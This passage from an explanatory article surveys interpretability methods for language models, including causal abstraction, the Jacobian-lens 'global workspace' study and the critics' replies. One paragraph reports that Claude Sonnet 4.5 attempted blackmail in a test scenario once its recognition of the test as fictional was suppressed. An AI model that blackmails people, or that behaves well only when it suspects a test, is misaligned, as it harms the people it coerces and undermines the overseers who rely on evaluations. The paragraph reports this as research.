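The observational predictions had the right sign less than half the time, mainly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The line used only the latent's strength at the last token, and many of the selected latents were active only at earlier tokens. Using all the positions removed most of this problem, but the predictions were still too large overall.

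The gradient was bound to predict the effects of very small steering steps, because that is what a gradient measures by definition. Its predictions for removing whole latents are more impressive. It also usually gave the right sign when the researchers steered by as much as a latent's highest recorded activation. When they steered five times as far, its error exceeded half of the predicted effect for most latents. Researchers therefore still need to test large interventions directly, even when they can predict the effects from the weights.

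Observational scores can still narrow the search for latents with large effects. When Guo and colleagues removed sets of up to ten latents on new prompts, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in every model and task. Sets chosen by FDFI had smaller effects on average than those chosen by gradient in three of the four models, but larger effects in Gemma-2-2B.

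### When several explanations pass the causal tests

More than one explanation of a network's computation can pass intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits for one behaviour, and several algorithms that passed causal tests on the same small network.

Tests of what a network computes often rely on causal abstraction, in which an alignment map links each variable of a proposed algorithm to some part of the network's activations. Researchers change a variable and the activations linked to it, then check whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

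For example, suppose a network multiplies three numbers, and researchers want to know whether it starts with the first two or the last two. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, they test the first possibility by replacing the product of the first two numbers, 2, with 8. If the network does start with the first two, its output should become 8 × 3 = 24. A sufficiently flexible map can identify the original input from its activation and substitute any activation that leads to 24, such as the one for 2, 4 and 3. To test the other possibility, they replace the product of the last two numbers, 6, with 8. The output should then be 1 × 8 = 8, and the map can substitute the activation for 1, 2 and 4.

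Both algorithms pass, even at a layer that only stores the three inputs and has not multiplied any of them. For this to happen, the layer must give different inputs different activations, so that the map can tell them apart. The later layers must also be able to produce every output the test requires, and the network must already multiply correctly without intervention. Many trained networks probably come close to meeting these conditions.

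The natural response is to restrict the map, and most researchers allow only linear maps. A linear map cannot calculate the product of three stored numbers, so a test limited to linear maps would correctly reject both algorithms at this layer. But if the layer stored the logarithms of the numbers, the test would accept both, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The restriction therefore helps only if it matches the way the network encodes information. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs assumptions about encoding, and that without assuming linearity there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

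Testing the map on new inputs would show whether it had only memorised the old ones, but a flexible map could pass this test by learning to do the multiplication itself. Fitting an equally flexible map to a network with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the map.

### The global workspace claim

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) combines a theory from neuroscience with recordings, interventions and an analysis of the weights. The theory holds that most brain processes are specialised and run in parallel, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity. If language models have such a workspace, the representations that a model can put into words should also carry the intermediate steps of its reasoning. Many components should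 read these representations, and routine processing should not need them.

To find these representations, the researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h_ℓ(t)

Multiplying this matrix by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens. The J-space component of an activation is the part that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can reconstruct.

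In Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaningful words appeared in the readout from about a third of the way through the network. In the last few layers, they were replaced by the next word of the output. Between these points, about 25 directions were typically active beyond what random directions would explain, but they accounted for less than 10% of the variance, so a theory of aggregate statistics could easily miss them. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout showed only about six of the words read so far at any one time.

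In a test of reasoning, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the readout contained "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. With so few questions, each figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points.

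Exchanging intermediate concepts, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly. This is evidence that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. If exchanging the animals worked because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should work at the same layers.

The researchers also derived a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. Each direction's J-space component held only 10 to 15% of its variance, but swapping that component changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, which fell to 6% when they clamped the relevant J-space values, so most of the remainder's effect apparently came from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space.

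**Routine processing.** When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in four kinds of task. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. In the last two tasks, a probe would have found information that the model didn't use, at least not in that form. The test covered only eight passages, but the contrast was very clear.

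**Sharing between components.** If a model's components share a general workspace, replacing "France" with "China" in its activations should change its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such question types, these replacements worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the evidence for a general workspace is mixed.

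The weights support the idea more clearly. In the middle layers, MLPs amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. The researchers also switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at copying these directions between tokens. The model's rate of reporting a concept they had inserted into its activations then fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Switching off random heads caused no such fall.

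Some of these results follow partly from the method. The lens selects directions with a large average effect on the model's output, so their influence on it isn't surprising, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The change from 8 to 6 is better evidence, because nothing in how the "ant" direction was constructed requires it to produce a 6. The prediction about routine processing is difficult to refute, because the researchers cannot say in advance which tasks need the J-space. They also suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, in which case the prediction could never fail.

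### What the critics said

Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are enthusiastic but point out that a transformer largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains a thought in the brain. They also ask for evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace.

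Gurnee and colleagues also blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions smoothly. From about the layer where the workspace seemed to begin, it jumped to one country or the other. The jump appeared in the full activation as well as in the J-space, so it is not just an artefact of the lens.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long question whether "broadcast" has its usual meaning here. In the original theory, the workspace connects separate modules, and nobody has shown that language models contain such modules. The data are also compatible with a set of representations that many circuits read but that is not a workspace in the full sense.

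Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that models store intermediate results in a shared space, but he is not convinced of all the details. His team tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. But in questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts, so the alternative explanation is still possible for Qwen. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because his team made mistakes or because the model was weaker.

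He also doubts one of the safety results. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a test scenario that gave it the opportunity. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They concluded that the model's recognition of the test had helped prevent blackmail. Nanda replies that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing those words in its visible reasoning, which would affect what it wrote next. Both would produce the same change in behaviour, so preventing the model from writing the words without changing its activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

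### What observation alone can refute

Recordings alone can refute claims about the statistics of activations. For example, they showed that the square-root rule for the length of the residual stream fails for Llama. They can also refute the claim that a layer lacks some information, since it takes only one probe that reliably reads the information on new texts. A failed probe is less conclusive, because the information may be there in a form the probe cannot read.

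Recordings can also count against some claims about computation. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step, a model has to find 21, then 42, then 49. In Claude Opus 4.5, these numbers reached the top of the lens readout in that order, with 42 about eight layers after 21. If 49 had come first, that would have been evidence against step-by-step calculation. The correct order does not prove that the model uses each number to find the next, so Gurnee and colleagues also replaced activations at different layers.

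To show that a network uses a representation, researchers need to intervene on it. If changing the representation has a clear effect, and a comparable change in a control direction doesn't have the same effect, then the representation matters in the texts they tested. Finding no effect counts against the claim only if they have also ruled out backup pathways that could compensate for the change.

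Claims about every possible input require examining the weights. For example, if all later components, including the output matrix, multiply a direction by zero, the network cannot read that direction on any text, although the direction could still have a slight effect by changing the length of the vector before normalisation. Examining the weights may also settle questions that a flexible alignment map cannot, such as whether any component in the multiplication example combines the first two numbers before the third is involved.
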